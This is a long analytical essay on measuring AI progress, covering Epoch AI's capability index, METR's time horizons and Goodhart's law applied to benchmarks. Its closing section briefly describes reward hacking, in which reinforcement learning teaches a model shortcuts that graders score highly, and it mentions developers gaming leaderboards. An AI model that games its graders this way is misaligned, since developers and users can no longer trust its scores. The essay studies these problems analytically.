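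The probability that the 2024 bend is spurious depends on how likely an acceleration was in the first place, as well as on the 38% false-alarm rate. If that prior chance was 50% and the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of a real acceleration to about 72%. That would be useful evidence but far from proof, and the real data did not quite set off the alarm.

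Later analyses strengthen the case for a change in 2024. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI placed the bend on 8 April 2024 and estimated slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Repeatedly resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The bent line beat a straight one in 90% of the resampled datasets by one standard criterion and in about 80% by another. However, there were only 17 record-holding models, and Epoch did not compare the bend with smoothly accelerating growth.

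Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well it predicted the following six months. They then added one more observation to the earlier part and repeated the test. They also ran the analysis on daily values interpolated between records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

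Three of the four measures showed acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which Epoch AI suggests may be why progress did not speed up. It adds that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer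 can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated.

The jump and the steeper slope are easy to confuse. On the lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, reasoning models started at 137.3 in September 2024, while other models were at about 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. Epoch's analysis of the December 2025 data forced the two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump. The September 2026 lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This probably explains why the bend seemed to come before the models that supposedly caused it.

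For forecasters, a one-time jump matters much less than a lasting change in slope. The steeper slope has lasted so far. The line for reasoning models gives a score of about 168 (90% interval 164 to 174) for Claude Fable 5.2's release date in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174, which is at the upper edge of that interval.

### When the tests follow the models

In August 2026 Lewis argued that changes in the tests may have produced the bend. Benchmark makers want to separate current models from one another and from the next generation, so they write questions that current models can just begin to answer. Around the time reasoning models appeared, benchmark makers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. An index that assumes a single general capability will count a gain in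 reasoning as a gain in every capability.

Suppose that from one generation to the next, models gain 4 points in factual knowledge and 12 points in multi-step reasoning. An index that weights the two equally rises by 8 points. An index that gives reasoning three-quarters of the weight rises by 10. Progress looks 25% faster on the second index, although the models' improvement is the same.

Lewis looked for signs of such a shift in the benchmarks' discrimination, the steepness of their curves. When Lewis ran Epoch's code, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards averaged about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. Without the fit's penalty on extreme values, the ratio rose to about 2. One would expect such a difference if newer tests matched newer models' strengths more closely.

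The argument also fits Epoch's four measures reasonably well. WeirdML, which showed no bend, is a single benchmark with low discrimination. By Epoch's figures, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score on WeirdML from 20% to 80%, versus about 13 on ARC-AGI. In the maths index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the others. Lewis thinks the bend in that index is smaller than in the ECI, but admits this may be wishful thinking. METR's task collection also combines easier and harder sets of tasks. If all the measures with a bend moved from older kinds of test to reasoning-heavy ones at about the same time, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

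Educational testers have a similar problem when they measure children's learning over several years. A seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old can't usefully sit the same maths test, so testers join the tests for different grades into one long scale, which they call vertical scaling. Lewis writes that, depending on the method, the joined scale can shrink or stretch at the upper end. Children then seem to learn more slowly or more quickly as they grow older, and little evidence can show which is right. The subject also changes, from arithmetic to algebra.

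The ECI's sparse data make its benchmarks even harder to join on one scale. By contrast, Lewis notes, a test of human ability may use hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

### How strong is the case against the bend?

Benchmarks with higher discrimination don't necessarily make the ECI rise faster, because the ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination and corrects for it. Without that correction, benchmarks with 1.5 times the discrimination would make steady progress look 1.5 times as fast, which is less than the speedup of 1.85 to 1.95 times in the two ECI estimates. The fit without a penalty gives a ratio of 2, which could account for the whole speedup, but only if there were no correction. Lewis's explanation therefore relies mainly on the shift towards reasoning.

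The difference in discrimination has other possible causes, several of which Lewis lists. The newer tests may be sharper, in which case the ECI may have handled them correctly. Or the older tests may only look less sharp because most of the data come from recent models, which score close to 100% on them, and it is hard to estimate how steep a curve is in the middle from scores near the maximum. Lewis also chose 2024 as the dividing line without a formal test, had to look up some benchmarks' release dates, and calls the analysis far from conclusive.

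As one check, Ho and colleagues removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated the average speed of progress. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall speed therefore does not depend on a few benchmarks. But if the newer benchmarks lean towards reasoning, a random selection of them will usually lean the same way, so the check can't rule out Lewis's explanation.

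A more direct test would score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, or refit the index with benchmarks of roughly equal discrimination. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone, reasoning that the data would be so sparse that noise could hide a bend. But if the bend survived such a test, it would be strong evidence against the argument.

Epoch and Lewis disagree less than it may seem, since both link the bend to reasoning models and note that the tests lean towards mathematics and coding. Models did start to improve faster on the mathematics and coding problems that dominate these measures. There is much weaker evidence that they improved twice as fast in general, because the measures contain few other kinds of problem and the only measure without a bend covers only a short period.

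Lewis accepts that these objections don't change the order of the models. ECI values and the models' ranks correlate at about 0.97, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. Another reasonable link function would change details, such as the gap between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1, more than the broad picture of large and continuing improvement. Some distortions are also too extreme to believe, and Lewis grants that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in its 250th power.

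A high correlation is poor evidence about speed, though. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would climb a hundred places instead of one, although the final model would be no better. Similarly, suppose one series rises by 1 for ten steps, and another rises by 1 for five steps and then by 2 for five steps. The second doubles its speed halfway through, yet the two series correlate at 0.99. A correlation of 0.97 between two scales therefore can't show whether a doubling of speed on one of them is real.

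Users' impressions can't confirm whether an index's slope matches the speed of progress. In a version of their analysis that used older data, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many users had found the first jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that sparse data on older models distorted the index. Lewis thinks the sizes of both jumps result largely from the statistical assumptions.

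## What time horizons add and where they fail

An ECI score has no unit, so readers can't tell from the number alone what a model can do. METR uses a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. The horizon is about four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

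### From a stopwatch to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, testing 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take eight hours or more.

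METR first times people with the relevant expertise, typically about four per task. It excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. The AI model then attempts the same task several times, and a program marks the results. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour, and it may finish an hour-long task in a few minutes.

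For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes. The number *α* is the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂(*t*) equals *α*/*β*.

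Suppose a model has an *α* of 3.6 and a *β* of 0.6. Its 50% horizon is then 2^(3.6/0.6), or 64 minutes. The curve gives this model a 77% chance on a 16-minute task and a 23% chance on a 256-minute task, which is a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in their data, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The model's 99% horizon is 19 seconds, although a figure so far from the 50% point depends heavily on the curve having the right shape.

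The time horizon formula closely resembles the equation behind the ECI, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. The result is therefore measured in units of time, which have a true zero. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, even if a model with twice the horizon isn't twice as capable. However, METR can use only tasks with a known human time, whereas the ECI can use almost any benchmark with percentage scores.

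METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, so going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from eight hours to sixteen.

### The flat stretch

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's public results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can vary in steepness but never fall. All the models share one curve, so its shape shows how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems in general. METR's researchers had also tried flexible curves, but their predictions didn't improve. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because METR fitted a separate curve to each model.

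The more elaborate of their two statistical models also lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same outcome. If attempts were independent, an AI model would always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks, but in the data the figure was 83%. Running a model ten times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of ten tasks.

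The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases take up the same height on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the new curve wasn't just following noise by predicting results on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fit. Their methods did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch affects the history of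 2023 and 2024 much more than today's horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a very good picture of ability on METR's tasks but a somewhat worse picture of task length, which is what most readers take away from it. The finding doesn't undermine the exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. Release dates play no part in the fit.

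### Whose working time?

A time horizon in hours is only as accurate as the human timings behind it. Nguyen and Fithian take these timings as given. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough. Many earlier critiques of the time-horizon method concern these assumptions. The critiques Nguyen and Fithian cite include Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph*, from January 2026.

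Critics of the task timings can point to METR's own data. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR couldn't obtain valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used a value from an expert instead. In the 2025 study, people made 558 timed attempts at tasks in HCAST, the largest of the study's three task collections, and only 286 succeeded. A "four-hour task" can therefore be one that took four hours for the people who completed it, while everyone else who tried it failed.

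The choice of people to time matters even more. When METR had contractors make some repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A model with a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

Kwa and colleagues reported that comparison themselves and accept that horizons can differ by a large constant factor between fields and between groups of people. METR mainly defends the trend. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its announcement of the study, METR acknowledges that the estimates depend on the choice of tasks and people but is fairly confident in a trend of one to four doublings a year. In the same month as Witkin's essay, METR also published a note by Thomas Kwa, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*.

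That defence is sound if the error is the same at every task length. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and correcting them would lower the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Models would then reach any given horizon 2.3 doublings later than the original chart shows, or about 16 months later with a doubling time of seven months.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that a task takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the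 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the slope of the trend. If it did, their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.6's twelve hours took about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were twenty-four hours, the doubling time would be 4.1 months. Critics of the timings therefore can't assume that better ones would show slower progress.

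To examine whether their tasks resemble real work, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both, so the evidence again supports the trend in time horizons better than their level.

### New tasks and a new doubling time

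Changing the tasks can also alter the slope. In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its measure with version 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4, although none of the models had changed.

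| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |
| Version 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

The difference between the last two rows looks small in days but large in yearly growth. METR points out that its new figure for the overall trend lies within the old confidence interval. But that interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share many tasks, so one would expect a smaller change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

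The chart also includes only some models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page with the current figures, warns that METR measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. Leaving out a model that would have set a record can shift a trend based on few points. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about version 1.1, says that Kwa and colleagues had only six data points when they first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months.

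### The join between short and long tasks

The case that progress changed speed in 2024 also depends on how fast models improved before then, and METR measured the older models largely on a different kind of task. HCAST's shortest tasks take people about one minute, which is too long for models from before 2023. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 software atomic actions (SWAA), very short tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Each is a single step, and many are multiple-choice questions, whereas the longer tasks require a model to act as an agent, running commands, reading the results and correcting its mistakes.

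Gregory Lewis suspects that a change in the tests produced the ECI's 2024 bend, and he thinks something similar could affect the time-horizon trend. Short and long tasks share a logarithmic scale of human time, but doubling from 10 to 20 seconds on a multiple-choice question may not add the same difficulty as doubling from one to two hours of programming. If the steps between short tasks are harder for AI, early progress will look slow, and the line will steepen once models move on to longer tasks. Guessing could add to the effect, because it inflates the weakest models' scores unless the scoring corrects for it, which makes the early slope too shallow.

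The dates fit this explanation only loosely. GPT-4 already had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, so the leading models had passed the join about a year before the bend. Every record since 2024 is well above the join, so the recent doubling time comes almost entirely from longer tasks, and the join can't have produced it. The older, slower pace that people compare with the recent one remains uncertain.

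Kwa and colleagues also calculated the trend without the short tasks. From 2023 to 2025, horizons on the longer tasks grew at a rate within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate for all tasks. This is good evidence that the short tasks don't create the exponential trend. But it provides little evidence about the bend, because it leaves out the models from before 2023 that METR wrote the short tasks for.

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is another possible cause of the bend in METR's published chart, but it probably explains little of it, because METR fits a straight line through the stretch and its published horizons follow ability almost exactly. The timing does fit better, since the leading models crossed the stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025. A chart of corrected horizons would be harder to read as a record of speed, because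 a small gain in ability in that range should produce a large jump in the horizon.

### Two measures or one?

Epoch AI found an acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. If the two measures are independent, each result makes the other more believable.

METR's time horizons and the ECI are independent in some respects. METR keeps most of its tasks private and times people on them, while the ECI uses no human timings. An error in a public benchmark's answer key would affect the ECI but not METR's figures.

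The measures also have a lot in common. Both rely heavily on technical tasks that a computer can mark, and both fit a logistic curve. METR's published horizons are almost interchangeable with abilities estimated from the same results, so the human timings mostly serve to express ability in units of time. Each measure is close to an item-response estimate of ability, and the skills they cover overlap. Their agreement supports a speed-up on technical, computer-marked tasks but adds little to the case for a general speed-up.

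Ho and colleagues found that capability estimates match time horizons, but the match would be more convincing if it held after controlling for release date. If, among models released around the same time, those with higher ECI scores also had longer horizons, the match would reflect more than newer models being better.

Forecasters already rely on the agreement between ECI scores and time horizons when they convert scores into horizons that METR has not measured. Naam uses one such conversion, which gives the best model of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. If 50% horizons are still about five times as long as 80% horizons, that model's 50% horizon would be around 130 hours. The longest tasks in version 1.1 take people about 30 hours, so the forecaster is extending a fitted line into a range with no tasks to check it against.

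### Running out of long tasks

METR's own estimates ran into the same problem in early 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about a year of progress at the recent pace.

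Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The collection has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than those for shorter tasks, and the best models solve nearly all the tasks. Cotra doesn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally, but still concluded that models were improving faster than expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, the interval for a single model ran from roughly five hours, the horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to well beyond 40 hours.

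When there are few long tasks, each one can change the estimated horizon a great deal. Suppose a collection has ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, and a model completes five of them, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. If it completes a sixth, and the curve keeps the slope from the earlier example, the horizon rises to nearly 26 hours. If there were a hundred such tasks and the model had completed fifty, one more success would raise the horizon only to about 17 hours. In a real fit, results on shorter tasks reduce this effect, but not by much once a model solves almost all of them.

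One lucky run or one faulty marking program could therefore look like several months of progress. A developer could produce the same effect by training on the few skills that the long tasks require. In December 2025, the pseudonymous writer shash42 published a LessWrong post called *How to game the METR plot*. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which stops developers from training on the exact questions but not on similar ones.

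The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and METR did so in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks take people far longer than the old ones. Some are also more open-ended, including tests of judgement on which models did worse than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

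The human times for the added tasks are estimates, according to the same summary. Long tasks are hard to time directly, since timing four people on a 100-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work. All the human attempts in the 2025 study together took 2,529 hours, enough for six such tasks. As horizons lengthen, METR has to rely more on judgement about how long a project would take, which reduces the advantage of using a measured unit.

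Difficulty may also not rise evenly with human time on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight line for tasks of up to about a day, but they see no reason why it should continue beyond that. A project of several weeks could be little harder for an AI than one of a few days if it consists of many short, separate pieces. It could be much harder if it depends on a decision in the first week that nobody can check until the last. A straight-line fit would give a horizon in either case, but it wouldn't show which kind of task had produced it. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time next to the horizons, so that readers can see how much harder tasks become with each doubling.

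## What happens to a measure when it is optimised

Most of the problems described so far would exist even if nobody gained from a high score. But developers do gain, and they can use scores to decide how to train a model and which version to release. Goodhart's law predicts that this pressure will weaken the link between a score and the ability it is meant to measure. How much the link weakens and whether anyone can correct for it depend on the mechanism.

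### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In each, someone cares about a goal, such as an AI's programming ability, but can see only a metric, such as a benchmark score.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. That version is probably better than most of the others, but it was probably also lucky on the test.

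Extremal Goodhart occurs when a metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified is an example. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. A weak model can raise its score mostly by programming better, but a model that has already solved nearly all the sound problems can gain more points only by guessing what a faulty test will accept or by remembering the answer.

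In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric by changing something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. Selecting answers with that grader then produces longer answers that are no better. Benchmarks that use AI judges are vulnerable to this because the judges tend to favour long answers.

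Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. A leaderboard's operators want to find the best model, while a developer wants its own model to come first. Landgrebe and Smith cite research finding that some companies privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. This exploits the same luck as the regressional example, but here the developer has a reason to maximise it.

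Only adversarial effects require a party with different goals, and even then nobody has to break a rule. Regressional and extremal effects arise from selection alone, so a careful researcher who picks the top scorer in good faith will run into both. Causal effects require an action, but it can be an honest mistake, such as training a model to write longer answers in the belief that users want them.

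The mechanisms also differ in how easy they are to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because one can estimate how much of a high score is noise and discount the score accordingly. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes sharply outside the observed range.

### Why the winner falls back

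A score can be written as ability plus an unearned part, which covers luck, the simplest case, and everything else that changes the score without a matching difference in ability.

Suppose 100 models take a test. Their abilities average 50 points with a standard deviation of 4, and luck shifts each score up or down with a standard deviation of 3. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, because variances add (16 + 9 = 25). If ability and luck are both normally distributed, the highest of the 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 62.5.

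Ability accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the variance in scores, so the best estimate is that 64% of the winner's 12.5-point lead over the average is real. That puts its ability at 58 and its luck at 4.5 points. Its score would fall to about 58 on a second, equally hard test with fresh luck, even though nobody cheated and the model did not get worse.

The winner is still the best choice, since 58 is well above 50. But sometimes the candidates hardly differ. If a developer tests twenty versions that would each average 60, and luck has a standard deviation of 2, the best version will score about 63.7. Publishing only that result gains 3.7 points with no improvement in the model. A rival with an equally good model that tested only one version would report 60 on average. Readers could correct for this only if they knew how many versions each developer had tested.

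Rare, large errors in a metric do more damage than frequent small ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers.

A leak of test answers can have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 models take the test above, and ten of them, chosen at random, had the answers in their training data and gain 30 points each. Those ten will almost certainly rank in the top ten, but their average ability will be about 50, the same as the average for all 1,000 models. The next ten will have an average ability of 58 or 59, so a buyer would do better to choose from them.

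### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Composite indices offer some protection against all this. Write a model's score on test *i* as

*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ·*C* + *g* + *e*ᵢ

Here *C* is the model's capability and *a*ᵢ is how strongly the test responds to it. The term *g* is an unearned gain that appears on every test, for instance from practice on the test format. The term *e*ᵢ is a quirk of one test, such as a lucky run or a few leaked questions. Averaging over *k* tests gives

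average score = *ā*·*C* + *g* + *ē*

Independent quirks of equal size shrink with the square root of *k*, while the common gain *g* doesn't shrink at all.

The next table shows how this affects a ranking. Model A has an ability of 62 and model B an ability of 60, every *a*ᵢ is 1, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 6 points. In the last column, B's developer has tuned B to the test format, which adds 4 points on every test.

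| Tests in the average | Typical error from quirks | Chance that A ranks first, no practice | Chance that A ranks first, B practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 59% | 41% |
| 4 | 3 points | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 2 points | 76% | 24% |
| 36 | 1 point | 92% | 8% |

Adding more tests makes the correct ranking more likely when there is no practice, but makes the wrong ranking more likely when there is, because averaging removes the luck that sometimes put A ahead. An error margin based on the quirks would shrink in both cases, so the wrong ranking would also look more certain.

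Averaging works well against a developer who targets a single benchmark. An unearned gain of 18 points on one of 36 tests raises the average by only half a point. But averaging also gives developers more reason to pursue habits that help on every test, because the effect of those habits on the average does not shrink as the index adds tests. Such habits include giving answers in the form a grading program accepts, or trying again until an automatic check passes.

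Agreement between benchmarks can't show how large *g* is. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category, and cites this agreement as a reason to build a single index. A single general capability would produce that pattern, but so would a common gain that some developers have and others lack. Still, test practice alone is unlikely to explain why models improved on so many different tasks.

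Comparing the tests within an index has the same limitation. Ho and colleagues fitted their index separately to benchmarks whose results AI companies report and to benchmarks whose results they don't. This comparison can reveal training aimed at particular benchmarks, but a gain common to both groups cancels out. Detecting *g* requires a test of the same ability on which the practised habits don't help.

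### Which test pays best

A developer that cared only about its index score would want to know where an extra point on a test would raise it most. This is easy to work out for the Artificial Analysis index, because each test has a published weight and a point adds the same amount at 40% as at 90%. For an index like the ECI, working it out takes a short derivation.

Suppose the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks are fixed, and the index chooses the capability *C* that minimises the squared differences between actual scores *s*_b and predicted scores *p*_b. Let *w*_b be the slope of the predicted score, meaning how fast it rises with capability. For the logistic curve in the ECI equation, with discrimination *α*_b,

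*w*_b = *α*_b·*p*_b·(1 − *p*_b)

At the best-fitting *C*, a small change in either direction no longer reduces the squared error, which gives the condition

Σ *w*_b·(*s*_b − *p*_b) = 0

Now let the scores change by small amounts Δ*s*_b. The estimated capability changes by Δ*C*, and each predicted score changes by about *w*_b·Δ*C*. If the model already fitted its scores closely, the slopes hardly change, and the condition becomes

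Σ *w*_b·(Δ*s*_b − *w*_b·Δ*C*) = 0

Solving for the change in capability gives

Δ*C* = Σ *w*_b·Δ*s*_b / Σ *w*_b²

An extra percentage point on a benchmark therefore moves the index in proportion to *w*_b. If two benchmarks each have a discrimination of 4, and a model scores 50% on the first and 95% on the second, the slopes are 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. Two extra percentage points on the first benchmark raise the capability estimate by 0.02/1.036, or 0.0193 units, while two on the second raise it by 0.0037 units. On the published scale, where a unit is about 24 index points, the gains are 0.46 and 0.09 points, a ratio of about five to one.

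Optimising for very hard tests also gains little. At a score of 10%, the slope is 0.36, so a point there is worth about a third of a point at 50%. The gain is largest on a steep benchmark that the model has half solved. Such a benchmark also distinguishes best between models, so an unearned point does the most harm on the most informative tests.

Epoch AI no longer calculates its general index this way. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current Bayesian model treats the noise in a score *p* as proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so noise is lower near 0% and 100%. A two-point gain at 95% therefore counts as stronger evidence than one at 50%, which almost exactly offsets the flatter curve at 95%. If the two benchmarks above have equal noise settings, a two-point gain on either raises the index by about 0.4 points.

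The new method still leaves an incentive to target some benchmarks over others. With the benchmark settings fixed, the value of an extra point is now roughly proportional to *α*_b/*σ*_b², where *σ*_b is the benchmark's estimated noise. For the same *α*_b, a point on a benchmark with half the noise is worth four times as much. The five-to-one ratio still applies to Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these take the benchmark settings from the general index and estimate capability with the older least-squares method.

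### Effort follows the reward

The formula shows how much each point adds to the index, but not how much effort it takes to gain that point. A developer might be able to gain five points on the nearly solved benchmark with the effort needed to gain half a point on the other, and would then choose the nearly solved one even though each point there adds less to the index.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Time spent on one task leaves less for the others, so a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher paid according to test results has a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. The model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and the employee responds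 strongly to bonuses.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the model to AI benchmarks. A designer announces how much each test item counts, and a laboratory then decides how much to spend on activities such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Costs rise with the square of effort. If the activities don't affect one another's costs and each improves one item, the laboratory's best choice is

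effort = weight of the item × score gain per unit of effort / cost factor

Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to writing code and to admitting ignorance. A unit of effort raises either score by the same amount, but the cost factor for admitting ignorance is four times as high. The laboratory will then put 80% of its effort into code. The split would stay the same even if users valued honest answers ten times as much as code, because value to users doesn't appear in the formula. Only the designer can change the split, by changing the weights.

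Haupt and colleagues also derive the best weights. For a single item, the weight should be

*v* = *x*·*w*/(*x* + *r*·*s*)

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily effort improves it, *s* is the variance of its noise and *r* is the laboratory's dislike of risk. An item with *w* = 1, *x* = 4 and *r*·*s* = 1 should get a weight of 0.8. If its noise variance were four times as large, the weight should fall to 0.5, because a cautious laboratory bears a cost when its investment may not show up in the score.

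Researchers estimated the cost of improving models' performance on individual questions in a collection of established tests that includes MMLU. Training on example answers was the cheapest method for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third and more pretraining for only 14%. An equally weighted average would therefore encourage laboratories to focus on whatever models can learn from example answers. The estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, so the shares may be quite different for leading models.

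This model also favours benchmarks, because it counts every gain in a score as a real improvement. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) drops that assumption. It models a contest in which creative effort benefits the organiser, while mechanical effort only inflates the measured result. The paper uses a language model to estimate both kinds of effort from code submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. It argues that contestants put too much effort into the mechanical kind, which AI has made easy.

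The AI model itself can also respond to rewards. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the economists' result to the relationship between a designer and an AI agent. Reinforcement learning can teach a model any shortcut that the grader scores highly, even one that nobody at the company wants.

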